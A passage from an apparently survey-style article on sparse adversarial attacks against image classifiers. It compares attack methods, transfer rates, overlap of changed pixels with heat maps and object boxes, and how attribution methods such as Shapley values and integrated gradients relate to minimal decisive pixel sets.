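A proof like this, combined with an attack, can establish the size of the smallest set. If a verifier shows that no four pixels suffice and an attack succeeds with five, the minimum is exactly five. Other sets of five may also work, but FocusBranch doesn't list them because it stops at its first successful attack. To test whether a particular pixel is necessary, one could forbid changes to it and run the verifier again. If the verifier then proves the picture safe against five-pixel changes, the forbidden pixel must belong to every decisive set of that size. That would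 be much better evidence about the pixel than its appearance in one attack. Such proofs are much harder for large photographs, since 50,176 pixels contain about a billion times as many five-pixel sets as 784 pixels do.

### Why do the reported counts differ so much?

On larger networks, researchers can only compare the sets that attacks happen to find. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack that thins out a dense perturbation, and compares it with other methods on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 for ImageNet. The table gives the average number of changes each method needed to fool the network on every picture, counting any wrong class as a success.

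| Attack | How it searches | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Thins a dense attack | 44 | 57 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | Thins a dense attack | 52 | 424 |
| SparseFool | Treats the boundary as flat | 76 | 234 |
| BruSLeAttack | Bayesian search without gradients | 93 | 164 |
| EGS-TSSA | Trains a network to generate changes | 105 | 549 |
| FMN | Gradient steps with an adjustable limit | 106 | 632 |
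| Sparse-RS | Random swaps | 167 | 758 |
| SA-MOO | Black-box search with several objectives | 173 | 1,392 |

Lin and colleagues describe these numbers as pixel counts, but their percentages only make sense if they counted colour values. They say 44 changes make up 1.45% of a CIFAR-10 picture, which is close to 44 out of 3,072 colour values, whereas 44 out of 1,024 pixels would be 4.3%. They also say a dense perturbation of an ImageNet picture changes 150,523 pixels, about three times as many as the picture has. Because each pixel has three colour values, their 44 changes could involve as few as 15 pixels, and their 57 as few as 19.

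Lin and colleagues may not have counted every method in the same way. They list the one-pixel attack as making one change on CIFAR-10, but recolouring one pixel usually changes three colour values, so that entry is probably a count of pixels. They leave this attack out of the 100% comparison because it fails on most pictures. Their average of 758 for Sparse-RS also looks high, since Croce and colleagues fooled a VGG network on every picture with 150 pixels, or at most 450 colour values.

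The number of changes reported for FMN depends heavily on the set-up. Cinà and colleagues, who count colour values for every attack, report a median of 7 on a standard CIFAR-10 network and 12 on an ImageNet ResNet-18. Lin and colleagues report averages of 106 and 632. The networks differ, and a few very difficult pictures can raise an average a lot while barely moving a median. Cinà and colleagues also count pictures the network already gets wrong as needing zero changes. Even so, gaps of 15 and 53 times are large for nominally the same attack.

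The exact ranking is therefore doubtful, but the attacks clearly find sets of very different sizes. In one example from Lin and colleagues, their attack changed 4 colour values while BruSLeAttack changed 425 on the same picture. The larger set need not contain the smaller one, and it may not be possible to undo 421 of its changes and still fool the network, because an attack can get stuck at an irreducible set of almost any size.

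### Do the attacks choose the same places?

Cinà and colleagues compared several attacks on randomly chosen pictures. FMN and VFGA, an attack that adds random noise to selected inputs, mostly changed overlapping regions. EAD, which penalises the L1 size of the perturbation, scattered smaller changes across the whole picture. Their own attack, σ-zero, didn't concentrate on any particular area. They conclude that different attacks can find different regions of vulnerability, and recommend using several together. This is good advice for testing robustness, but the disagreement between attacks makes it harder to infer a network's representations from the changed pixels. The comparison covers few pictures, however, and was made by eye.

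Even a change of optimiser can move the perturbation. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, compared an attack that limits L1 size with a second attack that uses almost the same limit. They set the strength of each so that accuracy fell to a third of its original value. Neither attack limits the number of changed inputs (L0). The L1 attack changed more inputs than the second on most networks, but on normally trained networks its changes were more concentrated on the main object. This difference in location largely disappeared after adversarial training. Since the networks and the effect on accuracy were the same for both attacks, the difference must come largely from the algorithm.

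No published study appears to measure how much the sets of pixels changed by sparse attacks overlap across different attacks, restarts or random seeds. Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS with ten seeds and found that its success rate was very stable, but they don't report whether the runs changed the same pixels. We would also expect a stable success rate if thousands of different pixel sets worked and each run found a different one.

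In the closest measurement available, Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, found that a network trained to generate sparse perturbations replaced over 30% of the pixels it perturbed in each pass through the training data. Some of the discarded pixels worked better than random ones, and the generator's success rate never recovered from losing them, so it wasn't just swapping equally good pixels. But this compares successive versions of one generator, not two runs of a finished attack.

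A direct study wouldn't be difficult. It could run each attack many times on the same pictures, prune the results, and divide the number of pixels two supports share by the number that appear in either. Two random sets of 50 pixels in a 50,176-pixel picture would share only 0.05 pixels on average. A fairer baseline would draw random pixels from the same part of the picture, because two attacks could overlap more than chance simply by both concentrating on the main object. The study should also measure distances between pixels, since two attacks that change neighbouring pixels on a dog's ear agree on the location even though their supports don't overlap.

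### Does a perturbation work on other networks?

Researchers have measured transfer much more often than overlap. To measure transfer, they find a perturbation that fools one network, apply it unchanged to another and check whether it fools that one too. Modas and colleagues did this with SparseFool on 4,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks. The perturbations fooled the other two networks only 8.2% to 28.2% of the time. They transferred better from larger networks to smaller ones, and Modas and colleagues call them "mostly network dependent".

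Lin and colleagues report much higher rates. Perturbations they computed on VGG-19 fooled each network on the following percentages of pictures.

| Attack | VGG-19 itself | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 99.9 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 96.2 | 84.6 | 55.6 | 47.5 |
| Sparse-RS | 96.0 | 85.2 | 46.8 | 48.2 |
| FMN | 91.8 | 83.4 | 43.0 | 46.8 |
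| GreedyFool | 19.2 | 10.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 |

VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, so it isn't surprising that perturbations computed on one often fool the other. Other results are hard to explain. GreedyFool perturbations computed on VGG-19 fooled that network on only 19.2% of pictures, although an attack with full access to a network normally succeeds almost every time. FMN perturbations computed on ResNet-101 fooled VGG-16 more often (82.6%) than ResNet-101 itself (60.1%).

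Song and Jung's test is cleaner because it counts only pictures that the second network originally classifies correctly. They computed perturbations on ResNet-50 with four conventional sparse attacks, including SparseFool and GreedyFool, each changing about 10% to 13% of the pixels. All four fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but none averaged a success rate above 20.27% on five other convolutional networks, or above 6.93% on five transformers, which have a very different architecture. Together with the SparseFool results, this suggests that attacks not designed to transfer usually transfer poorly. Generators trained for transfer do better, and the best version in their comparison averaged 42.09% on the convolutional networks.

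When a perturbation does transfer, the two networks share a weakness, perhaps because they learned features that overlap in similar ways. Their smallest decisive sets may still differ. For example, changing pixels p and q might fool both networks, while changing a third pixel, r, alone would fool the second. A transfer test would miss this because it only tries the changes to p and q on the second network.

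Failure to transfer is just as ambiguous. Sparse attacks often stop as soon as the first network's decision changes, so the image is only barely misclassified. If the same changes lower the second network's margin from 4 to 0.1, the attack fails even though the pixels matter a great deal to both networks. A slightly different colour might have been enough. To test whether the pixel locations transfer, one could keep the pixels selected on the first network, search for new colours on the second, and compare the success rate with that of random sets of the same number of pixels.

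Modas and colleagues show two images that they attacked with SparseFool on three networks separately. All three networks misclassified the Chihuahua as a French bulldog and the ostrich as a crane. The changed pixels fell around the same important areas in every case, but they were clustered on some networks and spread out on others.

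## Do the changed pixels lie on meaningful parts of the image?

SparseFool's changes to the Chihuahua and the ostrich fell mostly around the head, where a person would also look to identify the animal. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) describes similar patterns in CIFAR-10 images, where the changed pixels were often around an animal's eyes, ears, nose or mouth. Sometimes the changes also resembled the network's new class. They looked a bit like wings, a tail or a turbine when the label changed from bird to plane, and like antlers when it changed from another animal to deer.

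If this holds generally, sparse attacks could show which parts of a picture matter to a network's classification. But Modas judged the pictures by eye and wrote that the pattern appeared "in many cases", without counting them. It's easy to see antlers in a few scattered dots once you know the network classified the image as a deer. It would be fairer to show people the changes alone and ask them to guess the new class.

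### Scoring the overlap with a heat map

Xu and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a number. They compared StrAttack's changes with a class activation map (CAM), a heat map of where a network finds evidence for a class. The last convolutional layer of an image network computes the same set of channels at every position on a coarse grid. For class c, the heat at position p is

H_c(p) = Σ_k w_{k,c} A_k(p)

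where A_k(p) is the activation of channel k at that position and w_{k,c} is the weight of that channel in the class's logit. If a channel responds to beaks and has a large weight for "ostrich", the map for "ostrich" will be hot at the beak.

The interpretability score measures how much of a perturbation falls in the hot area. Let B be a mask that is 1 wherever the map exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 elsewhere. The score is

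‖B ∘ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

where ∘ multiplies the two entry by entry. It is 1 if every change lies inside the mask and 0 if none does. Over 500 ImageNet examples, StrAttack averaged 0.77, and Carlini and Wagner's dense L2 attack averaged 0.65.

These scores make the overlap with the mask look larger than it is. The score is a ratio of L2 sizes, so 0.77 means only about 59% of the perturbation's squared size lies inside the mask, and 0.65 means about 42%. A perturbation spread evenly over the whole picture would also score 0.65 if the mask covered 42% of it. The score also gives more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones. Suppose an attack changes one colour value inside the mask by 0.4 and nine values outside it by 0.1 each. The score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, although nine of the ten changes fall outside the mask.

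StrAttack's perturbations are also far from minimal. On ImageNet they changed 52,328 of 268,203 colour values on average, or about a fifth. The average was 5% for the easiest of nine target classes and 30% for the hardest. StrAttack is much sparser than the dense attack, which changed 98%, but results for StrAttack may not carry over to an attack that changes five pixels.

Keeping only the largest changes of a dense perturbation rarely produces a sparse one that works. When Xu and colleagues cut the dense perturbations down to as many changes as StrAttack makes, only 6.7% still worked.

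They also computed the score with an adversarial saliency map, which rates each pixel much as JSMA does. StrAttack again did better than the dense attack, though they concede that the gain doesn't look large. Heshmati and colleagues later used this version of the score and found that their grouped attack, ATOS, beat StrAttack. However, the saliency map and the attacks all rely on the network's gradients, so a high score partly confirms what we already knew, that the attack followed the gradient.

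### Why grouped changes cover the object and single pixels may not

*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) tests both grouped and ungrouped pixel changes. The method starts with a heavy penalty on the number of changed colour values and relaxes it in stages until the attack succeeds. No value may change by more than 0.05, which keeps the changes hard to see. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the ungrouped version changed 2,706 colour values on average, while the grouped version changed 7,711 but confined them to about 9 of 423 regions.

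Zhu and colleagues compared grouped perturbations with CAM heat maps for six pictures. They report that in five, the changes covered the most distinctive parts of the object. The ungrouped changes sometimes fell elsewhere. They give the sensible explanation that some single pixels off the object are more effective, whereas a grouped attack searches for the region with the largest total effect.

Suppose one background pixel can lower the margin by 5 while its neighbours have no effect, and each of 16 pixels in a patch on a dog's ear can lower it by 1. An attack that picks single pixels will start with the background pixel, while one that picks patches will start with the ear, where the total is 16. The network and the picture are the same, so the difference in location comes entirely from the attack's objective. This is a problem for learning from minimal sets, because the best evidence that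 changes land on the object comes from attacks that are designed to change more pixels than necessary.

The sixth picture shows a killer whale with its trainer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the position of the changes reflects a strong correlation between trainers and killer whales in the training data, and they say the heat map supports this. A network that recognises whales by their trainers would have a real flaw, so this finding is potentially more useful than another patch on a dog's ear. But the attack's target was "face powder", and a person seems a natural place to add evidence for a cosmetic. The changes may therefore have more to do with the new class than with the old one. To check whether the network relies on the trainer, someone could paint the trainer out and see whether the "killer whale" logit falls.

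### Hiding the old class or adding the new one

A changed pixel can help an attack by hiding evidence for the original class or by adding evidence for another. Lin and colleagues call these "obscuring noise" and "leading noise". In their main example, a sparse attack makes VGG-16 label a picture of a candle "toilet tissue". They compare heat maps from before and after the attack, made with Grad-CAM, a variant of CAM that replaces the weights w_{k,c} with averaged gradients. The original map highlights the wick. They classify the changes covering the wick as obscuring, and those within the shape of the supposed toilet tissue as leading. Their only other example is a canoe that ResNet-50 labels "wing" after the attack.

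Xu and colleagues described both effects in 2018, although Lin and colleagues later wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had explained adversarial perturbations this way before. Xu and colleagues attacked a few pictures that contained objects of both the original and the target class, such as a pug and a street sign. The changes suppressed the region most important for the original class and promoted the region for the target. They saw much the same with the dense attack, so this isn't specific to sparse attacks. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019), which covers adversarial attacks in general, also links the two effects to the image regions that distinguish one class from another.

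Every successful attack must lower the old class's logit or raise another's, so finding these changes reveals little. It would be more informative to show that particular pixels cause each change, which comparing heat maps by eye doesn't establish. One test is to restore only the pixels on the wick. If they were obscuring the candle, the "candle" logit should recover while the "toilet tissue" logit barely moves. Restoring the leading pixels should instead lower the "toilet tissue" logit and barely change the "candle" logit.

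There is also some evidence that few-pixel attacks affect the original class less than the new one. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared a few-pixel attack with a dense L∞ attack on a ResNet for CIFAR-10. After the few-pixel attack, the heat map for the true class barely changed, while the map for the wrong class changed much more, with the heat moving either towards the altered pixels or away from them. The dense attack, in contrast, strongly distorted the Grad-CAM map for the true class. However, Kotyan and Vargas judged the maps by eye, and a heat map is better at showing where the evidence lies than how much of it there is, so the evidence for the true class could have weakened without moving.

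### Comparing the changes with the object itself

CAM maps sometimes highlight the wrong region, so Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, used the boxes that people had drawn around the main objects in ImageNet. Their attack, SAIF, limits both the number of changes and their size. If A is the set of changed pixels and S the set of pixels in the box, their score is

|A ∩ S| / |A ∪ S|

On a ResNet-50, SAIF scored 0.126 when any wrong class would do and 0.118 when it had to make the network predict a chosen class. SparseFool, GreedyFool and TSAA scored between 0.001 and 0.006. Imtiaz and colleagues evaluated the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, far more than anyone has used to compare them by eye.

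This score depends mostly on how many pixels an attack changes. GreedyFool usually changes about 27 pixels, and SparseFool 80. If all of an attack's changed pixels landed inside a box of 15,900 pixels, about 18% of a 299 by 299 picture, the score would be only 0.002 for GreedyFool and 0.005 for SparseFool. The actual scores were 0.001 for GreedyFool and 0.006 for SparseFool, so they don't show that these attacks miss the object.

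SAIF's own score is also hard to interpret, because the text gives a limit of 2,000 changes for this comparison but the caption beside the results gives 200. With 200 changes, a picture can score 0.126 only if the box covers less than 2% of it, and most ImageNet objects are larger than that. With 2,000 changes, the box could cover up to 18%.

A better measure would divide the share of changed pixels that fall inside the box by the share of the picture that the box covers. If 80% of the changed pixels fall inside a box that covers 40% of the picture, they fall there twice as often as they would by chance, whether the attack changes 20 pixels or 2,000.

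Imtiaz and colleagues also noticed that the location of the changed pixels depends on the target. SAIF mainly changed the face when they tried to turn one animal into another, and the body when they tried to turn an animal into an inanimate object. They show only a few examples, but if the pattern is real, a picture has no single set of "important pixels". Attacking a dog picture towards "cat" would pick out different pixels than attacking it towards "sofa".

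### What changes on robust networks?

The link between changed pixels and visible features looks stronger on robust networks. An attack on such a network may have to add something that looks like the new class. The result can then serve as a counterfactual explanation, which is a small, meaningful change to the input that would have led to a different decision. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) argues that robustness to dense L2 attacks is necessary for making such explanations directly in the image. Its method limits the size of the change and searches for the image that the network most confidently assigns to the new class. This produces features of that class on robust networks but fails on ordinary ones.

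Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, also need robust networks. They found that earlier methods made spurious changes in the background, so they developed sparser perturbations that make subtle changes specific to the new class. They used these explanations to find ImageNet classifiers that relied on spurious features, which is closer to a practical use than most work on sparse attacks. However, the perturbations aren't minimal sets of pixels, because the method limits their L1.5 norm, which lies between L1 and L2, rather than the number of pixels changed.

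Heshmati and colleagues tried grouped changes on both kinds of network. In one example, they attack an ordinary vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches before processing it. The attack makes the network label a picture of a chickadee "vacuum", and the changes fall only partly on the bird. Even when the attack doesn't group pixels, the changes tend to follow the network's square patches, so their location reflects how the network is built as well as what the picture shows.

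Heshmati and colleagues then attacked two robust ImageNet networks on two randomly chosen pictures, using the version of ATOS that limits both the number of changed groups and the strength of the changes. The changes were visible and, in their judgement, resembled features of the new class. StrAttack also fooled both networks every time, but its changes weren't always meaningful. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, both networks labelled one of the pictures "snail", but the changes differed between the networks. They take this difference to reflect how each network represents the class. It could also arise because the attack settled on different solutions.

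Robust training may favour changes on the object because of how it reshapes the gradient. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the training loss (the error that training reduces) rises with input i. A small dense attack that can move every input by up to ε raises the loss by about

ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

because it moves each input in whichever direction hurts. Training against this attack therefore works roughly like adding a penalty on the L1 size of the gradient, which tends to push small entries to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* attributes the sparser maps of robust networks to a hidden penalty of this type. If the network becomes less sensitive to the background, an attack has more reason to work on the object. This explains small changes better than the large ones that sparse attacks often make, though.

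A network trained to resist dense attacks can also remain vulnerable to sparse ones. Modas trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ attacks, but SparseFool still fooled it on every picture. The median share of changed pixels rose only from 1.27% to 2.44%, or from about 13 pixels to 25. Modas reports how many pixels changed for this network but not where they were, so we don't know whether the 25 pixels formed something recognisable.

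Even a recognisable change wouldn't be evidence of overlapping features. If an attack paints a shell onto a slug and the network classifies the image as a snail, the network may simply have detected the shell, without any interference between features. The more clearly a change looks like the new class, the easier it is to explain without superposition.

### Could the attack or the heat map create the pattern?

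A block penalty pushes changes into compact regions, and objects tend to be compact too, so a grouped perturbation can look meaningful even when it contains no more information than a scattered one. Most people will see a single patch on a dog's head as a discovery, but will see a scattered set of pixels as noise even if 60% of them fall on the dog. To test whether the location matters, one could move the patch to random places, search for the best colours at each, and count how often the decision still changes. If it changes at half of those places, the head wasn't a special location for the patch.

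*XSPA* (2026) goes further by fixing the shape in advance, confining all changes to a thin X. It attacks vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them in words. The resulting captions often get the object or its attributes wrong, and the Grad-CAM maps become more diffuse or shift away from the object. An attack can therefore succeed even when the shape formed by the changed pixels doesn't depend on the picture. Their location may still matter, though, because an X drawn across a picture may well cross the object.

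Overlap scores can also mislead because photographers usually put the main object near the middle. An attack that favoured central pixels for any reason would seem to target the object. Comparing one picture's perturbation with another picture's heat map would show how much of the overlap comes from this central placement. If StrAttack still scored close to 0.77, the score would be little evidence that its perturbations depend on what is in each picture.

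Finally, agreement with a heat map is only as informative as the map. Suppose a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them, but the map highlights the hull. An attack that changes the water would then score low despite altering what the network mainly relies on, while one that changes the hull would score high because it matches the map's mistake. Maps computed after an attack are especially risky because, as Kotyan and Vargas found, altered pixels can shift the highlighted area towards themselves, so that the map agrees with the attack partly because the attack changed it.

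## Do attribution methods pick out the same inputs?

A heat map of image regions is too coarse to compare with a set of five pixels. Other attribution methods score every pixel, so we can check whether a sparse attack would change the highest-scoring ones. Often it won't, because most attribution methods don't measure the effect of recolouring a pixel.

### Three ways to score an input

Let f(x) be the output we want to explain, such as the margin. The plain gradient scores input i by

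gᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the network's output f rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays level. The gradient at full brightness is zero, although turning the pixel black would lower f by 1.

Integrated gradients get around this by comparing the picture with a baseline b, usually an all-black picture. They add up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real picture:

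IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

For the pixel above, this gives 1, the full rise.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the n inputs, F is the set of all of them, and v(S) is the network's output when only the inputs in S are known:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

An input's score is the average change in the output when that input is revealed, taken over all orders in which the inputs can be revealed. Until an input is revealed, we either set it to its baseline value or average the output over all its possible values. SHAP, a popular software tool, estimates these scores.

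The choice of baseline can rule out the pixels an attack would pick. If the baseline and a pixel are both black, then xᵢ − bᵢ = 0, so the pixel's integrated gradient is zero. Its Shapley value against that baseline is also zero, because replacing the baseline value with the pixel's own value leaves the input unchanged. JSMA attacks handwritten digits by switching pixels fully on, and most of a digit image is black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give a score of zero to every black pixel JSMA switches on, whatever the network has learned.

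### The same scores for opposite situations

Even with a sensible baseline, equal scores can hide a big difference. For example, with two on-off inputs, "x₁ OR x₂" outputs 1 if at least one input is on, while "x₁ AND x₂" outputs 1 only if both are. In this example, both inputs are on, and the baseline has both off.

For OR, the first input we reveal raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. For AND, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output to 1. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5 for both functions. But an attacker has to flip both inputs to change the output of OR, and only one to change the output of AND.

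| At (1, 1) | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Smallest decisive sets | Both inputs together | Either input alone |

The gradient rows use the smooth versions x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for OR and x₁x₂ for AND. The plain gradient does better than the other two methods here because it correctly shows that changing one input of OR has no effect. But it would also be zero for inputs that the function ignores completely.

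### Minimal changes and sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, so an attack has to change at least one input in every sufficient reason. Suppose a function has two inputs, both equal to 1. For OR, each input is a sufficient reason on its own, so the attack has to change both. For AND, the only sufficient reason is the two inputs together, so changing either is enough.

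Logicians have made this link exact. The irreducible decisive sets are exactly the sets that contain at least one input from every irreducible sufficient reason and would no longer do so if any input were removed. The same relation holds with reasons and decisive sets swapped. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a version of this duality for explanations that aren't tied to one particular input, and gives algorithms for computing adversarial examples from explanations and vice versa. The version for a single input came later, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains.

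An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient reason. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that an input is relevant exactly when it belongs to some irreducible adversarial example, which they call "minimal". So if an attack returns an irreducible support, every pixel in it belongs to at least one irreducible set of pixels that guarantees the original decision.

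This still doesn't mean the network relied on those pixels' original colours. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) proves that any input that can change the decision by itself belongs to every sufficient reason. That includes the background pixel in the earlier dog picture, which matters only because it isn't green.

Relevance is also a loose criterion. In the earlier example with 16,271 irreducible sets, all 25 pixels are relevant, including the 20 weak ones. Limiting how far inputs may move can make the criterion stricter, since a pixel that matters only when it turns bright green could then stop counting as relevant. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves the same duality for changes within a chosen distance.

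Huang and Marques-Silva assume that inputs take discrete values and that we can find minimal sets exactly. The first assumption mostly holds for images, since ordinary image files store each colour value at one of 256 levels. The second is much harder to meet. To confirm that a support of 50 pixels is irreducible, we'd have to prove for each subset of 49 that no choice of colours changes the network's prediction. Restoring pixels one at a time, with the other colours fixed, doesn't prove this, so supports found in practice may contain irrelevant pixels.

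### Can an irrelevant input get the highest score?

Huang and Marques-Silva also show that Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. In one of their examples, a classifier assigns class 3 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it assigns class 0 if x₂ = 0 and class 4 if x₂ = 1. When both inputs are 1, the decision is class 3, and only changing x₁ can alter it. But Shapley values computed by averaging over all values of the unknown inputs are 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

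This example depends on treating class numbers as quantities. If we explain an output that is 1 for class 3 and 0 for any other class, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, as we'd want. People who work with image classifiers normally explain a logit or a probability, so they wouldn't run into this problem.

Renumbering the classes doesn't always help, though. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of inputs from four up, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant input's Shapley value is at least as large in absolute value as any other input's. Suppose an alarm has four switches and sounds when switch 4 is on and exactly one of the other three is off. All four are on, so the alarm is silent. Turning off any one of switches 1 to 3 sets it off. Turning off switch 4 never helps set it off, so that switch is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values are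 about −0.12 for each of the first three switches and 0.17 for switch 4.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that irrelevant inputs should get no importance, which seems too strong. If switch 4 were off, no change to the other switches could set off the alarm, so an attacker would care a great deal about switch 4. Shapley values describe how an input shifts the output on average over many settings, while a minimal attack shows what would change the decision from the current setting, so the mistake is to use Shapley values to answer questions about the attack.

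One can also change what the scores average. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the problem comes from the choice of v(S), not from Shapley's way of sharing credit. *The Explanation Game* (2025) sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the decision, and to 0 otherwise. For the alarm, the first three switches then score 1/3 each and switch 4 scores 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires in general that a score be zero exactly when the input is irrelevant.

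Corrected scores pick out the same inputs that can be part of a minimal attack. But checking guarantees is hard for a large network, and the corrected scores are 0.5 for each of the two inputs in both OR and AND, so they don't show how many inputs an attacker has to change.

### Necessity and sufficiency on real data

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses two measures that do distinguish OR from AND. An input's necessity is how often changing it alone changes the decision. Its sufficiency is how much harder it is to change the decision when that input is held fixed. Each input of OR has no necessity and full sufficiency, and each input of AND has the reverse.

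They applied these measures to models trained on three tables of income and credit records. They ranked the columns with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input, and then searched for changes to 200 test cases. On the German credit data, which has 20 columns, changing any one of the top three columns succeeded less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the columns outside the top three succeeded almost every time. Holding a top column fixed barely made the search harder, so its sufficiency was close to zero.

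Seventeen columns naturally offer more ways to change a decision than one does. It is more informative that changing the top three together didn't always change the decision. The rankings were still of some use, since columns with higher scores were generally more necessary, with one exception.

Mothilal and colleagues also scored each column by how often their searches changed it. On the German credit data, the scores from one search method, DiCE, had correlations below 0.25, some of them negative, with those from SHAP and LIME. DiCE is designed to find varied changes, which pushes it towards columns with low scores. A method not designed for variety agreed moderately well with SHAP and LIME. Neither method minimises the number of changed columns, so a minimal sparse attack might agree with SHAP either more or less than they did.

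### When attributions are no better than guessing

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline. They are also linear, so if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that these attractive properties also limit what we can infer about a model's behaviour from the scores.

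Suppose two networks each take a single pixel as input, and its brightness is 0.8. Each network's output is 1 higher at 0.8 than at the black baseline, so by completeness the pixel's attribution score is 1 in both. But one network's output may rise as the pixel gets brighter than 0.8 while the other's falls, so an attacker can't tell from the score whether to brighten or darken the pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general version. Choose any two ways the output might respond to small changes in an input. If the networks under consideration are flexible enough, we can find one of each kind with exactly the same score, by adjusting what they do further away. Any test based on the score alone then satisfies

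specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting one kind of response when it is there, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the other is there. Flipping a coin does equally well. For small enough changes, by contrast, they prove that the plain gradient can always tell a sensitive input from an insensitive one.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved inputs by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether attributions showed which direction of change raised the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods such as the gradient did better on some tabular datasets, but were also close to guessing on images.

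The theorem concerns changes near an input's present value, with a baseline further away. It doesn't directly cover sparse attacks, which can turn a pixel any colour. Such large changes create a different problem for the gradient, because its guarantee applies only locally.

### How well does the gradient predict a full pixel change?

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures this directly. The paper stops a sparse search partway through, on pictures that are still classified correctly. It then tries recolouring each pixel outside the current set and restoring each pixel inside it, one at a time, and compares the change in margin predicted by the gradient with the true change.

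The table gives the correlation between predicted and true changes for added pixels, followed by two rank correlations, which measure only whether the gradient puts pixels in the right order. A value of 1 would be perfect, and a value of 0 would be useless.

| Networks | Adding a pixel: size of effect | Adding a pixel: order | Restoring a pixel: order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine CIFAR-10 networks robust to dense attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
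| Standard CIFAR-10 network | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Four ImageNet networks robust to dense attacks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Standard ImageNet network | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |

On ImageNet, the gradient is nearly useless for finding new pixels, but it ranks the pixels the attack has already changed quite well. This may be because the search kept only changes that lowered the margin, so the changed pixels differ a lot in how much they contribute, while most of the roughly 50,000 others have almost no effect. The advantage is much less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the gradient ranked new pixels at least as well as changed ones for four of the nine robust networks.

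These measurements come from partly attacked pictures, while people usually draw saliency maps for the original picture. GreedyPixel, another attack in the same comparison, is closer to a test of such a map. It ranks the pixels by their gradients on the original picture, then changes them from the top down without revising the ranking. When it changed 20 pixels, the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks still classified 48% to 69% of pictures correctly. With GRS, which chooses its pixels by search, they classified only 3% to 12% correctly. On the standard ImageNet network with 50 pixels, accuracy was 42.2% under GreedyPixel and 3.3% under GRS. The two attacks also choose colours differently, so the ranking may not account for the whole gap. Still, the highest-scoring pixels on the original picture probably aren't usually the decisive ones.

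### Why robust networks have sparser gradient maps

Training against L∞ attacks makes gradient maps sparser because, as explained earlier, it works roughly like a penalty on the gradient's L1 size. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, extend this argument to other kinds of attack. If g is the gradient of the training loss and h(δ) is the cost the attacker pays for the perturbation δ, then a small attack raises the loss by about

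max over δ of [δ · g − h(δ)]

Limiting the L∞ size of δ gives the L1 penalty. Limiting the L2 size of the change in each patch instead penalises the gradient patch by patch, which favours maps with connected regions.

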